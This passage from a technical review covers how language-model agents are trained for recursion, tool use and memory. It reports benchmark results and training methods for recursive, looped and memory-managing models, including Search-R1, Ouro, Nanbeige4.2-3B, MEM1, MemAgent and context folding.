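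RLM-27B, the best model in the table, learned from 8,015 synthetic runs by the root model and a smaller set of runs by the models it called. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab had Claude Opus 5.5 create the tasks from a separate sample of each of the eight benchmarks. Claude worked out a program that would solve each kind of problem, then wrote tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Some of these tasks used ready-made replies in place of real calls, which made training much cheaper. RLM-27B therefore trained on the kinds of problem in the test, but not on the test questions. Its gain of 12.4 points shows that a model can learn a way of delegating from artificial examples. The 2.4-point gain from reinforcement learning on short tasks is a better guide to how much training helps with kinds of problem the model hasn't been prepared for.

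### Whether one level is recursion

In most of these experiments, the root model calls models that can't make calls of their own. This is recursion of depth one, which a programmer might not call recursion. In the main GPT-5 tests, the root model called GPT-5-mini rather than itself.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab reply that depth one is as expressive as any greater depth. If a piece is too big for one call, the root model can split it further and combine the replies itself. But it then has to manage all of this in its own context, whereas deeper recursion would spread the work over several contexts. The objection is right about the terminology, but experiments would have to show whether the extra levels are useful in practice.

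Wang (2026) found in *Think, But Don't Overthink* that they did harm. He ran DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 at depths one and two, with 20 problems per condition. The table combines his OOLONG scores with those from *Recursive Language Models*. His records were shorter, at most about 65,000 tokens, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
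| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 | – |

On a simpler task, finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek was right every time on its own, 85 per cent of the time at depth one and 70 per cent at depth two. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth one and 344.5 at depth two. In one run, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory. In others, models returned Python code instead of an answer or spent over ten minutes writing out unrequested steps.

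The evidence on accuracy is weak. The drop from 85 to 70 per cent is three problems out of 20, and Wang ran each test only once. DeepSeek's score of zero without the harness is also misleading, because the model had found the answers but didn't give them in the required format. But the increase in running time is too large to be due to chance.

The benefit of recursion depth seems to depend on the model. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 rose from 58.0 at depth one to 76.0 at depth three, without training for recursion. Qwen3-Coder got worse with depth on most tasks, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute to its frequent syntax errors. Such errors accumulate when each call opens another session, as they do over the steps of a long task.

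Training can make deeper recursion useful. In the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with at most six levels of recursion, and it used up to ten on hard tasks. On long transcripts it nearly always used only one level, which is all that splitting a text into chunks requires.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested depth on chains of four problems, where solving one unlocks the next. They chose problems that RLM-27B solves 97.5 per cent of the time, so it should complete about 90 per cent of the chains if earlier work did not interfere with later work. In a single session it completed 55.2 per cent. A prompt suggesting that it hand the remaining problems to a new session lowered this to 47.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5 per cent. The same fine-tuning lowered the original Qwen3.8's completion rate from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent, since that model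 often failed on the individual problems.

### The parts of agency in a trained RLM

Choosing tools is the best supported of the five parts of native agency. RLM-27B decides what to search with code and what to pass to another model, and it makes at least one call in nearly every run. The recursive agents in the crafting game also adjust their call depth to the difficulty of the task.

There is also good evidence that training teaches the model when to stop. Before training, about a third of Qwen3.8's runs reached the turn limit, and the average run took 18.4 turns. With the trained model, RLM-27B, only 1.1 per cent of runs reached the limit, and the average fell to 6.5 turns. Its scores also rose, so it was not simply giving up early.

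A trained RLM manages part of its own memory. The code it writes determines what the session stores and what appears in the root model's context, and training cut the number of tokens RLM-27B's root model read per run from 263,000 to 44,000. But the harness withholds the prompt and shortens the output regardless of what the model does. This is more help than the minimal harness in the working definition provides, so some of the memory management is due to the software.

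The evidence for error recovery is weaker. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab observed that models often recovered from a poor first attempt at splitting a task, but this was before any training. RLM-Qwen3-8B became faster by making fewer mistakes, and the paper doesn't separately measure how well it repairs the mistakes it still makes.

The existing runs hardly test whether a model can hold a goal, because they last only six or seven turns, far short of fifty. Chains of four problems come closer to testing this, but the harness presents a new question after each correct answer, so the model doesn't have to remember what comes next.

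## Does training for iteration carry over to tool use?

Researchers tested the recursive models in the same kind of code session used to train them. The argument that iteration produces agents also requires a model to use tools it has never practised with. Its fourth premise treats a tool result as only more text, so a model with enough practice on its own reasoning should be able to do this. Most developers don't rely on that transfer and include the tools in training.

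### Training with a tool in the loop

The outcome-based method behind DeepSeek-R1 needs two changes before it can train a model to use tools. The first is to pause generation at each tool call. In *Search-R1* (2025), which extends the R1-Zero method to search engines, the model writes a query between two special markers. The training software then stops generation, runs the search, inserts the results and resumes generation. The model can search several times before it answers.

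The second change is to leave the inserted text out of the loss. Let *a*ₖ be the *k*-th stretch of text that the model writes, *H*ₖ the record before it and *o*ₖ the result that comes back. The probability of a whole attempt is then

*P* = π_θ(*a*₁ | *H*₁) · Env(*o*₁ | *H*₁, *a*₁) · π_θ(*a*₂ | *H*₂) · …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the π terms depend on the weights θ. The attempt therefore moves the weights in the direction

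*A* Σₜ *m*ₜ ∇ log π_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *A* is the attempt's advantage, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and the mask *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the software inserted. Without the mask, every successful attempt would also train the model to write search results itself, and so to invent them.

Suppose a user asks a model where the director of an obscure film was born. The model writes 60 tokens of reasoning, ending with a query about the film, and gets back 400 tokens that include the director's name. It writes another 50 tokens with a query about the director, gets back 400 tokens of biography, and writes 40 tokens that end with the name of a town. Apart from the question, the record now holds 950 tokens, and the loss covers the 150 that the model wrote.

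The model makes three more attempts at the question. In one, it names a town from memory and is wrong. In another, it looks up the film and then guesses the town. In the last, it makes both searches but copies out the town where the director died. With one right answer out of four, each token the model wrote has an advantage of 1.73 in the right attempt and −0.58 in the others. Both queries occur in the right attempt and at least one wrong one, so on balance training makes them more likely. Answering from memory becomes less likely, but only because the model's memory was wrong. If it had known the town, it would have earned the same reward without searching. Rewarding the answer therefore does little to teach a model to check what it already believes.

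*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of how training assigns credit to individual steps, describes this uniform advantage as the limitation that most of the methods it covers try to address. One of these methods, VinePPO, estimates the value of an intermediate point by sampling continuations from it. If 25 per cent of continuations succeed before the first search and 60 per cent succeed after it, the search is credited with the 35-point increase. Sampling from an intermediate point is easy with a chain of thought, because the software can return to any earlier text. If the model has also taken actions such as changing a database or sending an email, the software would have to restore the external state as well.

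### What models learn from practice with tools

Earlier methods taught tool use through prompts or demonstrations. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), good demonstrations are hard to produce in quantity, and recent work shows that models can learn complex search behaviour from outcome rewards alone. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains a model to combine reasoning and search without examples of the reasoning steps.

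*Search-R1* reports average improvements of 41 and 20 per cent for its two models over baselines that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software looks up passages and adds them to the prompt. The percentages are relative, so a baseline score of 30 would rise to about 42 or 36. The comparison held the search system, the training data and the original models constant. An advantage over RAG is plausible for questions like the one about the film director, because the second query depends on the first result.

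*ReTool* (2025) does the same with a code interpreter. It first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of calling the interpreter, then used reinforcement learning in which the model could run code during its reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the responses about 40 per cent shorter, perhaps because a short program can replace a long written calculation. The model also used code more often and earlier in its reasoning, and began to repair its own faulty code. This is evidence of two parts of native agency, choosing tools and recovering from errors, in a model that practised with the tool.

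Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) say in *ToolRL* that models trained by supervised fine-tuning struggle to generalise to unfamiliar tools. They also consider a reward for the final answer too coarse for tool use, since a model may call several tools with different parameters. A call with the right tool and one wrong parameter can get the same zero reward as a call to an irrelevant tool. They therefore studied how the type, scale and detail of the reward affect what a model learns.

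### Training without the tool

A direct test of transfer would be to train one copy of a model on reasoning alone and another with a tool, and then give the tool to both. The gains over RAG in *Search-R1* measure the benefit of practising with the tool, not whether training on reasoning alone carries over to tool use.

The nearest evidence comes from Nanbeige4.2-3B, the looped model that runs its 22 layers twice. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that came before any reinforcement learning on agent tasks. In RLHF, a second network scores the quality of whole responses. The model trained first on responses with written reasoning, then mainly on general requests answered without it. The table shows its results on PinchBench-V2, a test of everyday tasks for a personal assistant. The third column gives the share of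 outputs with formatting errors or that exceeded the length limit.

| Training so far | Score (%) | Faulty outputs (%) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 5.4 | 20,515 |
| RLHF with reasoning | 71.1 | 8.2 | 13,098 |
| RLHF without reasoning | 75.5 | 2.7 | 11,808 |

The score on agent tasks rose by nearly 20 points. The Nanbeige team's explanation is that many agent failures come from repetition, malformed output and failure to stop, not from bad reasoning, and that RLHF removes them. The table only partly supports this. In the first stage, the score rose by 15 points even though the share of faulty outputs went up, so something else must have improved too. The much shorter outputs suggest that the model wasted less effort.

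This shows that training on ordinary responses can make a model a better agent, at least in finishing properly. It doesn't show that the model could have learned to use tools this way, because supervised fine-tuning had already included many records of agents at work. In its last stage, these records made up 68.9 per cent of the text the model learned to produce.

There is less evidence of transfer from tools back to reasoning. The model that Zhai and colleagues trained on search was neither better nor worse at mathematics afterwards. Nanbeige4.2-3B improved at mathematics, programming and agent tasks over the whole of its reinforcement learning, but this included separate training on reasoning.

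A model trained to reason at length may think when it should act, as DeepSeek v3.2 did when it recalled magic numbers instead of searching for them. To discourage wasted turns, the Nanbeige team scored how much new information each turn contributed and how accurate the tool calls were, and added these scores to the reward for the final result. During this training, the rate of wrong actions fell by about 20 per cent, and the score on held-out tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The team used only fairly easy tasks with short records, which gave a small model larger and steadier gains than hard tasks did.

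### Reinforcement learning on looped models

Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, had less success with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned their models on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and programming, then tried two versions of reinforcement learning on a collection of maths problems. Neither did significantly better than fine-tuning alone.

The first attempt had to work around Ouro's exit gate, which lets easy tokens leave the loop early, because fast text-generation software requires every token to take the same path through the network. The team therefore generated text with all four loops, saved the prediction from each, and then picked the first loop at which the gate would have stopped. The loss covered only the loops up to that point. But the text had come from the fourth loop, so the model was learning from choices its earlier loops had not made.

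In the second version, the model always used four loops, both to generate text and to learn from it. Training ran normally but did not improve the results. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. Despite the fixed count in training, the model still used fewer loops afterwards when that helped, and the researchers could not explain why.

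Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, propose a different explanation. GRPO, the group-comparison method behind DeepSeek-R1, adjusts the probability that the model assigns to each token after the last loop. An Ouro model makes a prediction after every loop, but the reward acts on the earlier ones only indirectly. Williams and Tureci therefore replace the usual log-probability of a token with a weighted sum,

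ω₁ log *P*⁽¹⁾ + ω₂ log *P*⁽²⁾ + ω₃ log *P*⁽³⁾ + ω₄ log *P*⁽⁴⁾,

where *P*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the token's probability after loop *t*. The weights ω add up to one, and in the main experiments they are the exit gate's stopping probabilities. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, a successful attempt raises the token's probability after every loop, with twice as much weight on the second as on any other. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

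Ouro models were trained on mathematics for 140 steps with each method. The table gives percentage scores for the 2.6-billion-parameter model. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and MBPP tests the ability to write short programs.

| Test | Before | GRPO | Reward on every loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
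| GSM8K | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| GPQA | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |
| MBPP | 61.3 | 61.3 | 64.6 |

The AIME scores are low because Williams and Tureci limited answers on AIME to 3,072 tokens. Zhu and colleagues reported 64.7 per cent on AIME 2024 for the same model before this training, about twice the best score in the table. On MATH-500, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 38.4 per cent with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 79.6 per cent with 4,096. Rewarding every loop made answers shorter, so more of them finished within the limit. Williams and Tureci describe the shorter answers as the method's main advantage. They found that this advantage persisted up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is still short for a hard competition problem.

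Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, worked with scores much closer to Ouro's original ones. Averaged over three years of AIME, the larger model scored 55.5 per cent before further training and 56.6 after GRPO, which fits Zhu and colleagues' experience. Their own method raised the average to 62.4 without using correct answers at all. The model writes text using the prediction after its second loop, and training then moves that prediction towards the one after the fourth loop by reducing

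KL(*P*⁽²⁾ ‖ *P*⁽⁴⁾),

a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. During each update, the fourth-loop prediction counts as a fixed target. But all loops use the same weights, so the update changes the fourth loop as well, and the next update uses the new version as its target. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a small enough update improves both loops if its direction is useful for the task at each of them. A version with a frozen target reached 59.4 per cent.

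Their models also improved on exam questions and programming after training only on mathematics. Like the results of Williams and Tureci, this shows transfer between kinds of reasoning. Neither group tested whether the models became better at using tools.

However, ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a looped model. It improved Nanbeige4.2-3B on agent tasks with the number of passes fixed at two. Loopie, which also runs every layer twice, was trained with it on mathematics until its results stopped improving, and then on programming. Even when the reward applies only to the last prediction, backpropagation carries the training signal through all the loops. Ouro's difficulties therefore seem to come partly from its variable exit and its earlier fine-tuning.

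### Looped models as agents

Nanbeige4.2-3B is the only one of the three looped models whose developers have published a broad set of agent results. It has 3 billion parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables. In the comparison below, SWE-Bench Verified tests models on fixing problems in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 on completing tasks at the command line, and MCP-Atlas on using tools on real servers.

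| Test | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.6 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.1 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | 57.8 | 47.4 | 30.5 |

The looped model does better than ordinary models with about three times as many parameters, but its training was also unusual. The team took past changes from public software projects, restored each program to its state before the change, and had agents reproduce the change. Hidden tests determined which attempts were used for training. The agents ran in several harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenHands, so that the model would not depend on the conventions of any one.

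Successful attempts often contain bad steps. The team also masked these steps out of the loss during fine-tuning but left them and their consequences in the record, so that the model could learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* does not compare the finished agent with an unlooped version trained in the same way. Before this agent training, the model was already ahead of similar-sized rivals, scoring 53.3 per cent on GPQA compared with 43.1 for Qwen3.5-4B. An older, unlooped Nanbeige model scored 36.2, but the new one also had more and better training text. Looping may well have contributed, but these results can't show how much.

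Loopie provides no evidence either way. It was trained on some examples of tool use, but Gao and colleagues say they did not explore agent tasks extensively and leave them to future work. Ouro's developers concentrated on reasoning. So no published result for any of the three separates the effect of looping on complete agent tasks from the effect of the other training.

### Whether looping improves the calls

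*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned looped and ordinary models on the same examples of tool calls. Two of the looped models were converted from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B using the method of McLeish and colleagues, and the researchers compared them with the unlooped originals.

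The main test, BFCL, has four parts. "Simple" requires one call to the only available tool, and "multiple" requires one call to the right tool out of several. "Parallel" requires several independent calls to one tool. "Parallel-multiple" also requires several calls, but the model must choose which tools to use. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the looped models running eight loops.

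| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.8 | 28.5 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 21.4 |
| Looped Llama | 43.5 | 40.5 | 31.0 | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| OLMo | 59.2 | 50.0 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 39.1 |
| Looped OLMo | 55.0 | 58.0 | 26.5 | 14.5 | 41.8 |

Popescu and colleagues conclude that looping mainly helps with tasks that require several calls. The looped models score about twice as high as the originals on the "parallel" part, which fits this conclusion, but scores on the hardest part, "parallel-multiple", hardly change. "Simple" counts twice as much as each of the other parts in the overall score, and more than two-thirds of Llama's overall gain comes from the two parts that need only one call. Some of the gain may come from the additional training that turned the originals into looped models.

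The comparison between Ouro and ordinary models is less informative. After the same fine-tuning, the larger Ouro scored 86.4 overall and Qwen3-4B scored 56.7. But the version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 90.9, so the fine-tuning evidently worked poorly for Qwen3. Ouro did better on NESTful, where later calls use the outputs of earlier ones, solving 37.1 per cent of the tasks compared with 34.5 per cent for the instruction-following version of Qwen3-8B.

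Popescu and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and changed only the number of loops. Accuracy on tasks with several tool calls generally rose with more loops, and letting each token in Ouro stop looping early gave a better balance between accuracy and computation. This shows that the models use their loops when they choose calls, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary model would choose worse, because a model trained to use several loops can be expected to do worse with only one.

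These tests also cover only a small part of the agent loop. In BFCL, the task ends once the model has written its calls, so it never receives a result and never has to recover from a failure.

### What two loops cost over 200 calls

Popescu and colleagues write the argument of a later call as

*a*ⱼ = φⱼ(*x*, *o*₁, *o*₂, …),

where *x* is the request, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are results of earlier calls, and φⱼ is whatever the model does to combine them. More passes through the layers can improve φⱼ. A model might, for instance, notice that a date in one result rules out a name in another. But no number of passes can supply a missing *o*.

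The extra passes delay every token the model writes. If a task needs *N* calls, the model writes *n* tokens per call, one pass takes *t* seconds per token, the loop count is *R* and the tool takes τ seconds, the total time is roughly

*T* = *N* (*n* *t* *R* + τ).

Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, the model writes 300 tokens before each call, and each pass takes 0.02 seconds per token. The model then writes for 6 seconds before each call with one pass per token, 12 seconds with two and 24 seconds with four. The table gives the total time with a quick tool, such as a web search, and with a slow one, such as a large set of software tests.

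| Passes per token | Tool takes 4 seconds | Tool takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 4 hours |
| 4 | 1 hour 33 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

With two passes, the task takes 60 per cent longer with the quick tool but only 9 per cent longer with the slow one. This calculation leaves out the time the model takes to read the results, which also grows with the number of passes. To match the time of a one-pass model with the quick tool, a two-pass model would have to finish in 125 calls instead of 200, or write half as much text before each call. The shorter answers that Williams and Tureci obtained would therefore be valuable in an agent if they carried over to tool use.

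A second pass could justify the delay by making calls more accurate, even if the agent makes just as many. If all 200 calls have to be right and each is right 99 per cent of the time with one pass, 13 per cent of runs succeed. If a second pass raised accuracy to 99.5 per cent, 37 per cent would succeed. With the quick tool, and starting over after each failed run, the average time to a success would fall from just over four hours to less than two and a half. The experiments on tool calls don't show whether looping improves accuracy in this way on long tasks, where an agent can also repair some of its mistakes.

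### Time horizons and what they combine

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a widely used measure of their ability to complete long tasks. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the longest tasks in the collection, because few tasks are left to show where it starts to fail.

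A simple model shows why a time horizon can't identify the source of an agent's ability. If a model fails at a constant rate λ per hour of human work, its chance of completing a task of length ℓ is exp(−λℓ), and its time horizon is

*H* = ln 2 / λ.

Anything that halves the failure rate doubles the horizon. More passes through the layers could do this by improving each decision, reinforcement learning with tools could do it by teaching the model to recover, and a better harness could do it by preserving what the model has already worked out. New models usually differ from their predecessors in several of these ways at once, so even if a model such as Astra does use recurrent depth, as reported, a longer horizon would not show that the loop was responsible. Showing that would require a comparison that changes only the loop, as the test on ARC-AGI-3 changed only the harness.

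## What has to persist between steps

Long tasks also require memory. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results, the full record is 400,000 tokens long. GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens would fill up after 136 steps. The KV cache for the full record would take up about 28 gigabytes at DeepSeek-V2's 69,120 bytes per token, while the record's text would take up less than 2 megabytes.

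The agent could instead keep a note of 8,000 tokens and rewrite it at every step. The context would then hold at most 18,000 tokens (the old note, the 2,000 new tokens and the new note), and the cache would shrink to about 1.2 gigabytes. But writing 8,000 tokens 200 times makes 1.6 million tokens, four times the length of the full record. The note would therefore save memory, but it would save time only if it were much shorter or the agent rewrote it less often. By the last step, the note would also have to summarize a history fifty times its length.

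### Five carriers

Information can pass from one step to the next in five main ways.

| Carrier | Capacity | Lifetime | Main cost | Who can read it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a looped model | One vector per position | Normally one token | A pass through the block for each update | The model | Everything that didn't reach the cache or the chosen token |
| KV cache | Grows with the text, up to the context window | Until the text leaves the context | Memory, and more attention work per token | The model, though people can read the text behind it | Whatever leaves the window |
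| Notes and files | As much as the disk holds | As long as someone keeps them | Tokens for writing, searching and reading | People and other models | Whatever the agent didn't write down or can't find |
| Fixed recurrent state | The same however long the text | The length of the sequence | The same for every token | The model | Details that later ones blur |
| Weights changed during use | The number of adjustable weights | Until a reset | A training step for each update | The model | Older details, and where they came from |

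A looped model's state contributes the least to memory. Huginn's core repeatedly updates a vector of 5,280 numbers at each position, but once the model has chosen a token, the software normally discards that vector and starts the next token's loop from a new one. Only the keys and values computed along the way stay in the cache. More loops can therefore improve a decision without helping the agent remember it 100 steps later.

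A fixed recurrent state avoids the growing cache by merging everything into one object. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a simple version, called linear attention. If *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the key, value and query for token *t*, the model updates a matrix *M* and reads from it by

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ, *y*ₜ = *q*ₜ*M*ₜ.

With vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix has 589,824 entries, as many as one layer's cache holds for 384 tokens, and it never grows. But stored items interfere with one another. Suppose the keys for two web pages, C and D, have length 1 and overlap by 0.5. A query for page C then returns C's value plus half of D's. This interference accumulates over a long text. Newer designs reduce it by letting the model fade old content, or by removing a key's old value before adding a new one.

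### Notes that the model rewrites

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to work with a memory of nearly constant size. In each turn, the model writes an internal state, which combines notes on what it has found with reasoning about what to do next, and then writes a search query or an answer. When the search results arrive, the model merges the old state, the query and the results into a new state. The harness then deletes everything except the original task and the latest turn.

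The reward depends on whether the final answers are right, not on how short the notes are, but the model can earn it only if the necessary facts survive every deletion. Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long sequence so that credit can pass back to an early note. A mask lets each token attend only to what was in the context when the model wrote that token, so each token has the same probability it had then, even though that context has since been deleted. The training method, PPO, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each token, so different parts of an attempt can receive different credit.

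Zhou and colleagues trained the model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 at once. The table gives the average number of right answers per task. A-MEM is an external memory that stores notes in a database and retrieves them by similarity.

| Questions in the task | MEM1, 7B | Qwen2.5 14B, full record | Qwen2.5 7B, full record | Qwen2.5 7B with A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
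| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline claim of a 3.5-fold improvement compares the trained model with the 14-billion-parameter one on 16 questions, where the larger model had largely stopped working. The trained model still worked, but it answered only 12 per cent of the 16 questions correctly, down from 35 per cent when it was given two. Increasing the number of questions from 8 to 16 raised the number of correct answers by only 0.1. Memory may not be the reason for the low accuracy, since a limit of 20 turns left little more than one search per question. The largest context the model needed grew only from 640 to 1,040 tokens.

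The model also learned to keep separate notes for each question and to switch to another question when it got stuck. But the harness supplied the number of remaining turns at every step, because a model without access to its past has trouble stopping at the right point.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, tested rewriting over far longer texts. Their model reads a document in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk *c*ₖ, it replaces its note *m*ₖ₋₁ with a new one of about 1,000 tokens,

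*m*ₖ = *W*(*q*, *c*ₖ, *m*ₖ₋₁),

where *q* is the question and *W* stands for the model's writing. It answers from the question and the last note alone, so it can't recover a fact that it has dropped.

Every token of every note in an attempt gets the same advantage, which here is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. A 60,000-token document, the length used in training, takes 12 notes. If one attempt in four is right, all 12 of its notes receive 0.75. Every note in the other three attempts receives −0.25, even if the only mistake was dropping a name from the third note.

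The trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 81.3 per cent of questions correctly for texts of 7,000 tokens and 71.9 per cent for texts of 3.5 million. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size, built for a window of a million tokens, fell from 61.7 per cent to zero at 896,000 tokens. To read 3.5 million tokens, the trained model rewrites its note 700 times. If a fact had a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would survive all 700 only about half the time, so the trained model must be more reliable than that. In texts of up to 448,000 tokens, accuracy was on average no lower when one necessary fact came at the beginning and the other at the end.

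Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure also beat the plain model, but its accuracy dropped substantially as texts grew longer. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the model's ability to keep the right information over many more rewrites than it had done in training. This task is easier than an agent's because the model is given the question before the text, and the rest of the text is only a distraction. When an agent is repairing a program, it may not become clear until fifty steps later that an early error message was important.

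### Folding finished subtasks

An agent can also wait until part of a task is finished before deciding what to keep. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model two extra tools, "branch", which opens a subtask with its own instructions, and "return", which ends it with a message about the outcome. The harness then replaces the branch's intermediate steps in the context with that message. Unlike a subagent with an empty context, a branch starts with everything in the main thread, so the software can reuse the KV cache. A branch can't open further branches.

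Sun and colleagues found that a reward for the result was not enough to teach this well. They added penalties for particular tokens. Let *r* be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, and let *p* be the penalty on a token. Its advantage is

*A* = (clip(*r* − *p*, 0, 1) − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where "clip" keeps the first term between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 for main-thread tokens once the main thread has filled half the window, except in turns that open a branch. It is also 1 for failed tool calls, and 0.2 for a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by GPT-5-nano. If two of eight attempts succeed, a full penalty changes a token's advantage in a successful attempt from 1.73 to −0.58. In a failed attempt, it changes nothing, because the reward is already zero.

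The table shows percentage scores for a model with 36 billion parameters. The first four rows are results after reinforcement learning.

| Method | Largest active context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 327,000 tokens | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summary whenever the window fills | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, reward for the result only | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
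| Folding, with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Folding, before training | 32,000 | 42.0 | 49.2 |

Folding did at least as well as keeping the full record, with a tenth of the active context. It led by 12 of 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus, which could be chance, and by 3 of 500 tasks on SWE-Bench Verified.

On BrowseComp-Plus, training on the result alone raised the score by nearly 15 points, but it also lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300. The share of runs that finished within the limit fell from 80.6 to 73.8 per cent. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens and 93.5 per cent of runs finished.

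The skill also extended to longer tasks. Training allowed at most 10 branches, but when Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one task, the model opened an average of 32.6 branches. Its advantage over keeping the full record also grew.

In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out a further difficulty with training summaries like any other action. A summary determines what the model sees later, so when training changes the summaries, it also changes the situations in which the model must act. Their method computes separate losses for summaries and actions, and adds a term that keeps the model's behaviour with the short context consistent with its behaviour with the full one. They report more stable training and a 5.19-fold speed-up.

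Badly configured summarization can ruin training without stopping it. *T1* (2026) describes a run in which 98.3 per cent of full summaries failed because the requested length didn't fit the context budget. The software used a short fragment of the history instead, and the agents repeated work they had already done. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and a developer could easily have thought the agents were being more thorough.

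### Memory in the weights

Titans, from Google, stores the past in the weights of a small network that keeps learning while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key *k*ₜ and a value *v*ₜ. The memory network *M* should return the value when given the key, and its error is

ℓ = ‖*M*ₜ₋₁(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖².

Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient of this error as a measure of surprise. The updates are

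*S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ, *M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ,

where θ sets how strongly the new token counts, η how much of the recent surprise carries over, and α how much the memory forgets. The model computes all three from the token itself. To read from the memory, it sends a query through *M* without changing the weights.

As a toy example, let *M* be a single number that starts at 0, and let the key and the value both be 1. With θ at 0.25 and no carry-over or forgetting, the first update raises *M* to 0.5. If the same pair appears again, the error is smaller, so *M* rises only to 0.75. If α is then 0.05 for fifty tokens that add nothing, about 8 per cent of the stored value remains.

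Ordinary training teaches the rest of the model how to use this memory, which works alongside attention over a limited stretch of recent text. Behrouz and colleagues tested versions with up to 760 million parameters on language, time series, DNA and finding items in long texts. None of these tests involved an agent. They say the design scales to contexts of over 2 million tokens, and they prove that it can solve problems outside TC⁰, the complexity class to which ordinary transformers are limited.

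Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design because Google had published no code. In their film-recommendation test, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard model scored 0.45. They then froze the rest of a language model and let only the memory learn from new text. After 50 passes through the data, the results had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes they got worse. This suggests that a memory can't simply keep learning while the network that reads it stays the same, but it doesn't refute Titans, because the model was small and the language task differed from the original.

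Researchers later tried learning during use in agents. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates a model's weights during an episode by training it on its own record. This helps while the record contains new information. But a stuck agent trains on its own repetitions and becomes more likely to repeat itself, so the method gives less weight to phrases that earlier updates already contained. The method raised success rates by up to 5.0 points on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and by 4.9 on SWE-bench Lite, using up to 1.9 times the resources. The gains came mostly where a model could already do the task but drifted over a long run.

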